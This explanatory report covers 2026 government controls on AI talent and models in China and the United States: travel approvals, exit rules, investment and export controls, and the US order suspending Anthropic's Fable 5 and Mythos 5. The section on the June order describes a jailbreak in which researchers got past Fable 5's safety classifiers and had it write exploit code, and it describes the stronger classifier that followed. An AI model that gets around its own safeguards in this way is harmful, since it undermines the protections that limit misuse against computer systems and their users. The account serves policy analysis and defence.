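# National security restrictions on a country's own AI researchers and developers

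## What a government can restrict, and on what grounds

Domestic restrictions on AI are limits that a government places on AI researchers and developers within its own jurisdiction for national security reasons. Some apply to people, such as a rule that a scientist needs permission to travel. Others apply to research, finished models or the companies that own them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the most capable models to a small number of firms in the United States and China. In 2026, both governments tightened their control over the people and companies that make these models.

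Two invented people in real circumstances show how this works. The first is a researcher at a private Chinese AI company who has a paper at NeurIPS, a major yearly machine learning conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. Because officials consider her strategically important, she must ask for approval to leave the country. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the practice covers some founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that officials choose them by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer alone.

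According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the developer of the Claude models received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own staff, so a researcher working there on a visa would have lost access to Mythos 5 that evening even if she had helped to build it. A foreign-born colleague with permanent residence would have been exempt, because the legal definition of a foreign person, set out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, excludes permanent residents and citizens. Two weeks later, a second letter from the Commerce Department, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic's foreign staff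 to use Mythos again.

Export controls on chips and economic sanctions also put duties on domestic companies, which have to refuse the sales, but they are meant to deprive parties abroad. In March 2026, for example, NeurIPS barred organisations on the US Treasury's sanctions list from taking part. In response, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), China's largest professional body for scientists stopped funding trips to the conference and recognising its papers. Unlike a domestic restriction, the American rule was aimed at foreign organisations and did not limit the work of American researchers.

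American export controls can also apply inside the United States, under a doctrine about *deemed exports*. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, including one of its own engineers, the law treats this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Whether merely using a model counts as such a release is disputed, and Harvard Law Review calls the claim that it does "a considerable stretch".

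### The ingredients of a frontier model, and what can leak

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and only a few organisations, the frontier developers, can build one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names three main inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Roughly, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and other material and uses many thousands of specialised chips to have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of it. After each round, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the next predictions slightly better. Later stages give the model tasks and adjust the weights again based on how well it did. The result is a very large file of numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them.

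Algorithms depend on a good deal of know-how, the practical knowledge of how to build something, including what people learn by doing and never write down. This know-how matters partly because, according to Scher, many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and finding out which takes a large and expensive experiment. An engineer who has watched the failures knows what to skip, and a new employer gets that knowledge by hiring the engineer. Few people are in this position. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable worldwide estimate, though the figure ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted.

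Customs officers can stop a crate of chips. Most of the rest is information, and it gets out in several ways.

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss, because anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission or help. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights can spread around the world within hours. Source code and training methods don't give a thief a working model, but they make it faster to build one. Methods are also hard to guard, because many are, in Scher's description, small pieces of knowledge, and a researcher could pass one on in conversation. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide.

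Even a model's answers can leak its abilities or sensitive information. In *distillation*, a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, to copy some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by the export-control specialists Khawam and Schnabel, gives the example of an employee who tests an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. If the model has that knowledge, even a single answer may contain information that the law already controls.

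All of these leaks can contribute to *proliferation*, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals, but at different speeds. Stolen weights provide a model's capability immediately but become outdated as newer models appear. Know-how takes longer to use because the recipient still needs chips and data, but it helps with the next model as well as the current one. A government therefore needs different tools to prevent theft of the weights than to keep departing engineers from sharing what they know, and a travel ban does little to prevent theft of the weights.

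### The tools, by what they hold back

**People.** The bluntest tool is *exit control*, under which a person needs official approval to leave the country or may not leave at all. For example, ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving* (2026) reports that under China's new border rules, in force since 15 September 2026, officials can keep a citizen in the country for breaking technology export rules if the breach endangers industrial or technological security. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese authorities have held the passports of academics and state-company executives for years, but the focus on AI and the reach into private firms are new.

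Personnel vetting lets people stay in their jobs but checks their background, foreign contacts and finances before they get access to sensitive material. Under a US presidential memorandum of June 2026, security agencies may offer AI companies help with these checks. Exclusion by nationality bars people based on their citizenship, without individual checks, as the order to Anthropic did a week after the memorandum.

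Governments can also restrict what knowledge people pass on while leaving them free to move. Classification makes it an offence to disclose certain information. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret by default from the moment somebody thinks of it, a doctrine called "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies impose secrecy orders on individual patent applications with national security implications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists this act among its precedents. Pre-publication review requires researchers to show their results to an official or a committee before publishing them. Scher proposes such review for AI research under a future treaty.

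Withholding a single research result can matter a great deal, even without a government order. In 1940, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb began to hold back their own papers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of the episode in which the key paper reported that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. The effect of withholding the paper depended on that mistake, however, and the basic science of the bomb was already public.

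Restrictions on knowledge would also be the hardest for the US government to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. The US constitution permits that only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think free-speech law probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, which would leave the government freer to restrict the finished model than the ideas behind it.

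**Models and weights.** Under a licence requirement, a developer must get permission before passing on a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule imposing export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski present the June 2026 order as the next step in a sequence of controls that began with chips in 2022, moved to weights, and then reached access to a model that never leaves the developer's computers. The order was formally a licence requirement, but in effect it excluded people by nationality and, because Anthropic could not sort its users that way, cut off everyone's access to both models.

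A government can delay a release without forbidding it. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for officials to see certain models before any other outsider does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Even voluntary reviews can burden developers. According to Axios, OpenAI called the government's reviews of its own model unsustainable.

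**Firms and capital.** A company can carry all of the above across a border in one transaction. Governments therefore reserve the right to approve investment, and they can block or undo a sale or restrict relocation. Beijing demanded that Meta, the American owner of Facebook, unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. Part of the grievance was that Manus had begun in China and moved to Singapore. After the dispute, China moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. Rules about capital can also restrict the transfer of know-how. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes Chinese outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff abroad, or giving guidance and training across borders, where this relates to prohibited exports.

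### Misuse, lead and control

Governments usually give several reasons at once for these measures. The opening clause of China's border rules lists national sovereignty, security and development interests. Supporters of restriction also combine reasons. Mark and Scher want models held back until the government can vouch for them, to prevent "catastrophe, misuse, and a loss in national competitiveness". These aims are separate, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for another.

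In June, officials in Washington cited the risk of misuse as grounds for restriction. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, reports from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models. A restriction meant to prevent harm would naturally cover any model with the dangerous ability and anyone likely to abuse it. Nationality is at best a rough guide to who those people are, since an American criminal can break into a hospital's network with the same model that a Canadian engineer would use to defend it.

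Keeping a lead over rivals also gives a government reason to withhold things that endanger nobody. For example, a cheaper way to train a model may provide months of *lead time*, the interval before others reach a capability that the first developer already has. Controls on nationality and travel make more sense on this ground, and a restriction should lapse once rivals have caught up. The word "lead" applies only loosely to China. Bloomberg describes the country's travel curbs as a way both to protect Chinese technology and to catch up with the United States. A country in second place still has secrets that the leader may lack, and engineers whom the leader would like to hire.

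The remaining ground is control of the industry itself. Governments are least likely to announce this one, so outsiders mostly have to infer it, as several did in June. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) records that some observers saw the order as further punishment of a company that had refused the Pentagon's contract terms. President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". That sequence suggests a punitive motive but doesn't prove it, and the letter stated a different reason. RUSI's analysis emphasises the quarrel less than *securitisation*, in which officials recast an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may settle it outside ordinary politics. On that account, a government may want the power to decide who gets a model even when it has no particular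 misuse in mind.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* treats government control as close to inevitable. It argues that every technology with both civilian and military uses that materially changes the power of states has come under government authority in its security applications, whoever invented it. This is a plausible description of what governments attempt, but it is too strong as a forecast of the control they manage to keep. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, the industry pushed back, and by 2000, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the government had dismantled most of the restrictions.

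## How China controls the travel, work and sale of its AI talent

In March 2025, Chinese officials were warning AI researchers about trips to the United States. By October 2026, the government was also controlling their travel, their companies' funding and the export of their models. Much of this is based on published regulations, but the travel approvals for leading researchers and founders are not. The government has not published the criteria or the names, and outsiders know of the approvals from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

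### Travel approvals

At the start of March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province were telling AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. According to Nover (2025), who summarised the story for GZERO Media, the reported fears were that travellers might reveal how far China's technology had come, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations. There was no formal ban. A few weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had met the heads of AI companies and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty".

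DeepSeek's staff also began to hand in their passports, though the date is unclear. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, written in May 2026, dates this both to "earlier this year" and to a March shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 came out in early 2025, and the same article says staff gave up their passports at about the time of the Journal's story, so the date is very probably March 2025. Employers hold the passports on the grounds that staff may have access to state or commercial secrets. Some employees are told that this is company policy and others that it is government guidance. The Next Web calls the result an exit ban without judicial review.

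China then adopted a firmer system, which requires strategically important people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported the requirement on 26 May. There is no public list of the people it covers, so researchers learn that it applies to them when someone tells them.

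On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the approvals now extended to some families. Huang (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, explains that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for a short trip. It is unclear whether this applies to the relatives of everyone on the list. Two of Bloomberg's sources, quoted in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), said that agencies had told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' trips. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time. Spouses and children probably know few trade secrets, so the likelier purpose is to give executives who travel alone a reason to come home, though this is an inference.

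The reports on approvals and families go back to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the outlets in Taiwan and Ukraine that repeated the September story did not confirm it independently. But the practice is believable, because the Journal had described official pressure on the same group of people a year earlier and China's published rules have since moved in the same direction. The number of people it affects is much less certain. The Next Web imagines it growing from a handful of DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers, and expects the government to find that many hard to police.

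### The published exit rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved new rules on exit and entry on 29 June 2026. According to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026), Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July as Order 841, and the government published them on 31 July. They took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) reproduces the text issued by Xinhua, the state news agency, with an English translation. Article 4 gives officials three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

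| What the person has done | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and served a period of administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention ends |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person returns |
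| Broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | No period stated |

The ground in the last row poses the greatest risk to AI researchers. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a note for the law firm DLA Piper, describes it as one of the order's expansions of exit bans. This ground requires a breach of the rules but no actual harm, because a breach that "may endanger" security is enough. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times takes the phrase to mean that the authorities will act before any damage occurs. He adds that a ban on leaving is not an arrest. Bans on the other two grounds last at most three years, but an engineer who broke technology export rules could in principle be barred from leaving indefinitely.

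Officials must normally tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to challenge it. Under Article 6, they can withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A case about leaked AI technology could easily fall under that exception, and the engineer might only discover the ban at the airport.

*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a briefing from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, interprets Article 4 more broadly. It says the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even if nobody has broken an export rule. The article's wording looks narrower, since every ground it lists begins with something the person has done wrong. But Chinese officials did not need Order 841 to keep people in the country. CISTEC mentions reports that they stopped the chief executive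 of the start-up Manus from leaving in March 2026, six months before the order took effect.

According to ABC News, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, posted that the rules are aimed at those who break the law across borders and not at members of the public who travel for lawful purposes. The order's text mostly supports this. Song and Guan (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the order adds no general requirement for approval to leave. Outside observers worry that its terms are vague. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), thinks that officials can easily adjust what counts as a security offence, and that the outside world will learn how they do so only from actual cases.

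Order 841 and the unpublished approval lists can both keep an AI researcher in China, but on different grounds. People on a list need permission to travel even if they have broken no rule. Article 4 of the order does not mention lists, AI or strategic importance, and officials can use it against an engineer who is on no list if he has breached export or technology trade rules. When Beijing adds a technology to its export catalogue, more people could therefore face an exit ban.

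### Manus and foreign money

In April 2026, Beijing demanded that Meta undo its purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents. Officials also prevented Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to Fortune. The two businesses had already started to combine by the time of the demand, although news stories often say that China "blocked" the sale. Huang reports that Meta has since begun to separate their operations and data systems.

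Manus remained within Beijing's reach despite its Singapore headquarters and American owner. This was probably partly because its founders were in China, since a government has a good deal of influence over a company whose founders cannot leave. Bloomberg, as quoted by InternetUA, reports that the deal increased officials' fear of losing technology and talent. Huang cautions that there is no evidence that the Manus case led directly to the new requirement for families.

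In late April, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and several other bodies also told leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to refuse US-origin capital in coming funding rounds unless they had clearance first. The Next Web reports this as an instruction to particular firms, so it resembles the travel approvals more than a published investment law. The site also reports that several start-ups, including Moonshot, were considering moving their legal registration from overseas back to mainland China, because of the Manus affair and signs that companies registered offshore would find it harder to get approval for a Chinese stock market listing.

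Since 1 July 2026, the State Council's published rules on outbound investment have governed money and people sent abroad. The rules apply, for example, when a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore. Article 13 requires investors to comply with the rules on technology exports when they invest abroad, according to *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun. The clause on sending technical staff abroad, quoted by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, affects the engineers who would work at such a subsidiary.

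That clause applies only in relation to prohibited exports, so a company can still send an engineer abroad to sell an uncontrolled product. Article 15 gives officials more discretion. Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026) reports that under this article, government departments carry out security reviews of overseas investments that "affect or may affect national security", so a possible effect is enough, as in Order 841.

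### The draft export controls

The catalogue of controlled technologies therefore matters for people as well as for models. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of it. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report, the draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export if they followed the required procedure.

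The outright bans in AI cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. The restricted category matters more to commercial developers. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that it could include any model with at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above the size threshold. Size alone would be a poor test because developers keep making smaller models more capable, but the capability criterion could cover some of those.

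The controls would have large exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reports that they would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). This is nearly the opposite of the American order of June 2026, which cut off access to models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese authorities were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, but the October draft does not go that far.

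The draft also does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Chinese developers release many models openly, but a company would still need a licence before releasing a new controlled model. The ministry promises a simplified procedure for open-source exports.

The ministries have required exporters to register certain overseas technology transfers since the day the draft list appeared. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. Registration let the government see a transfer in advance, but it did not open a new market for the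 company. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and public consultation ran until 15 November. The final version may differ from the draft in its thresholds and exemptions.

### The reasons Beijing gives

In a statement quoted by Chan, the commerce ministry says the draft aims to strengthen basic security, prevent misuse, and keep AI "under human control". Its example of misuse is a system that writes and modifies malicious software by itself and could threaten critical infrastructure. The ministry also presents the revision as routine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry said the measure is not directed at any specific country.

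Experts quoted in Global Times speak more openly about competition. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. He also complains that certain countries hold back Chinese research while forcing technology out of China.

Order 841's stated aims include protecting the lawful rights of travellers as well as the national interests named in its opening clause. Much of the order is unrelated to AI. At a press briefing described by Song and Guan, officials said they mainly wanted to fill gaps in the protection of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of visa agents. ABC News reports that one aim is to keep citizens from being tricked into working for gambling and phone-scam operations overseas.

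The risk of misuse is a sensible reason to control copies of a model more tightly than online access, because a company can monitor its online customers and cut them off, but a foreign criminal with a copy can run it unsupervised. That risk does not explain why officials would pick researchers for travel approval by their strategic importance, or why an AI company should need clearance for American money. Protecting the industry from foreign rivals explains both, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests this is the motive for the travel curbs.

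### One founder, three plans

Lin, an invented founder, runs an AI company in Hangzhou. Her newest model has 2.2 trillion parameters, and she has not released it.

An AI specialist in China wants to speak at a conference in Vancouver in January and take her husband and son along. If officials have told her that she is strategically important, she needs approval for the trip, and her family may need it too. Otherwise, she can travel like anyone else. In both cases, Article 3 of Order 841 requires her to give her true reason for travelling. Immigration officials can ask for documents and electronic data to check it, and they can refuse to let her leave if she lies, for example by describing a week of meetings with investors as a holiday.

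A Chinese AI researcher who gives a talk abroad should have no trouble if it covers published work. But if she explains an unpublished training method over dinner, and that method is on China's export control list, she may have exported controlled technology. The commerce ministry could then bar her from leaving China again.

At the conference, an American fund offers to invest. If Lin's company received the April instruction, she must turn the money down or get clearance first. Taking it through a fund in another country may not help, because the instruction concerns where the capital comes from. A smaller company that received no instruction has no published rule to consult and would have to ask.

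Lin then considers moving the company to Singapore, as Manus did. Setting up a business there counts as an outbound investment, which officials can review for its effect on national security. Copying the model to a server in Singapore is a technology export. Under the draft catalogue, she would probably need a licence because of the model's size, and the interim rules may already require her to register the transfer. She also wants to bring five engineers, which the outbound investment rules would restrict if their work involved prohibited exports. If she is on an approval list, she needs permission to leave too. Even if she completes the move, a later sale to an American company could end as the Manus sale did.

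She could win customers in Singapore more easily by staying in Hangzhou, because the draft would let her sell access to the model over the internet without an export licence. If her customers wanted faster service, her company could run the model in its own data centre in Singapore, for which the ministry promises simplified licensing.

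## How the United States has restricted its own AI developers and their foreign staff

Engineers at American AI companies can generally travel freely, without the kind of approval China requires. American restrictions instead limit who may read source code, hold model weights or, for 18 days in June 2026, send questions to either of two models. They grew out of an old rule under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

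### How an export can happen at a desk in California

If an AI company in San Francisco shows certain files to an Indian engineer it employs on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India. This deemed-export rule is in section 734.13 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The company's lawyers have to check several things to determine whether it needs a licence.

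The US deemed export rule treats sharing source code or "technology" with a foreign employee in the United States as an export to that employee's country. Technology means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Training code is source code, and model weights are probably technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. The developer needs a licence to share the code or technology only if the regulations require one for sending it to the employee's country. That country is the one where the employee most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, so sharing code with an engineer who became a Canadian citizen before moving to California would count as an export to Canada. The rule stops applying to employees once they get a green card.

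An export also requires the company to *release* the technology, which means actually revealing it to her. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. If her password would open a folder of training code but she has never opened it, the company has not exported the code to her.

When all these conditions hold, the company must apply for a licence specific to her. According to Just Security, the application includes her résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere, and the company has to keep her off the controlled work while it waits. Exceptions let companies skip this process for nationals of some partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

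Until June 2026, the rule barely restricted access to frontier models themselves, because the government's list of controlled items did not include them. The rescinded Biden rule on model weights would have added them. The engineer could normally work on her employer's newest model without a licence, as long as the work did not give her access to other controlled information.

The rule does not cover published research. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts material already available to the public, including conference papers, open-source code and widely distributed software. Harvard Law Review traces the exemption to the constitution's protection of free access to information. The exemption also makes practical sense, since requiring a licence to tell an engineer something she could download at home would protect nothing. It does not cover a developer's unpublished training methods.

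BIS also did not treat the remote use of software as an export. A customer in Delhi who uses a program on a server in Oregon gets the program's results but not the program. BIS applied this reasoning in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still has them on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by an American law firm. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it. The bill alone is weak evidence that BIS lacks this power, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has. The opinions are better evidence because they come from BIS itself.

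### A voluntary review

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and officials began to prepare for more models like it. President Trump postponed an executive order on the subject in May and signed it on 2 June. Earlier drafts set the government's early access to new models at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final version sets it at 30 days.

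Executive Order 14409, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with computer security. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which it chooses with officials. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

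All of this is optional. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits this to David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, who feared that a licensing system would serve the biggest companies. However, the clause does not take away powers that officials have under other laws, including export law.

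The order also contains no rule about foreign employees. The Information, a technology news site quoted by Just Security, reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at all American AI companies from frontier models. Companies objected, and the idea was left out. The memorandum on vetting, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, came three days after the order.

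The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models because developers may decline to take part. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a power that did not require a developer's consent.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

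Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government. The official said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

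Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on the Friday afternoon. It was an *is-informed letter*, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS had earlier used such letters to limit Nvidia's sales to China. The letter to Anthropic required an individual licence before the company could send either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

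American customers with foreign staff also had to be careful. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for the law firm's clients, warned that a foreign employee might use a controlled model without logging in to it, for example through a sales tool that passes requests to Anthropic in the background. The firm advised companies to find every program that might do this.

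Officials gave different reasons for the decision. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios emphasised the jailbreak. In July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the technical assessments.

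These reasons can be compatible. If a jailbreak bypasses Fable 5's safeguards, a foreign intelligence service could get the abilities of Mythos 5 through a public website. But a jailbreak does not justify taking Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's foreign engineers, because that model already had fewer safeguards and they did not need a jailbreak to use its abilities. To justify that part of the order, the government would have to think that the engineers might pass on the model or its abilities. In its public statements about the case, the government has not accused any of them of this.

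Anthropic objected the same day to both the evidence and the procedure. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to the company, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything new. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

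Two weeks later, Anthropic published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

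Anthropic sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests and also many harmless ones that look slightly similar, so that a small mistake does no damage. The company says Amazon's method got past the block on harmless requests and reached routine defensive work, while the dangerous abilities stayed blocked.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the tests are specific enough for others to repeat. If the tests are right, the shutdown did not keep the demonstrated abilities from Chinese military intelligence, which could get them from a Chinese model. The tests don't show what the next jailbreak might have unlocked. A government that knew its own systems were vulnerable could reasonably want a few weeks to fix them, and the official's comments to Axios suggest that this was part of the plan. It is less clear why that required a ban by nationality, since Americans also break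 into American computers.

### How the government let the models return

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Axios, he wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

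The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, Anthropic's Indian engineers could use Mythos 5 but would have needed a licence for Fable 5, which has more safeguards. This makes more sense as a judgement about customers than about the engineers, because anybody can sign up for Fable 5, while only a short list of known organisations uses Mythos 5.

On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. He said on social media that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" suggests that the model needed government permission, although an executive order four weeks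 earlier had disclaimed any permit system.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are extremely strong. If that is accurate, the original alarm is harder to explain.

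Anthropic also published four commitments to the government, some of which continued work that it was already doing:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, notify the government, and share its intelligence reports before publishing them.
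- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

### What was new in law

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal bases. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

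Neither provision was new, but the Commerce Department used them in new ways. It treated a model itself as the controlled item, whereas the Biden rule had covered only weights. Mayer Brown believes this is the first time the department has treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. This is difficult to fit with the legal definition of technology, which covers only information required for some other item, because the letter did not name one.

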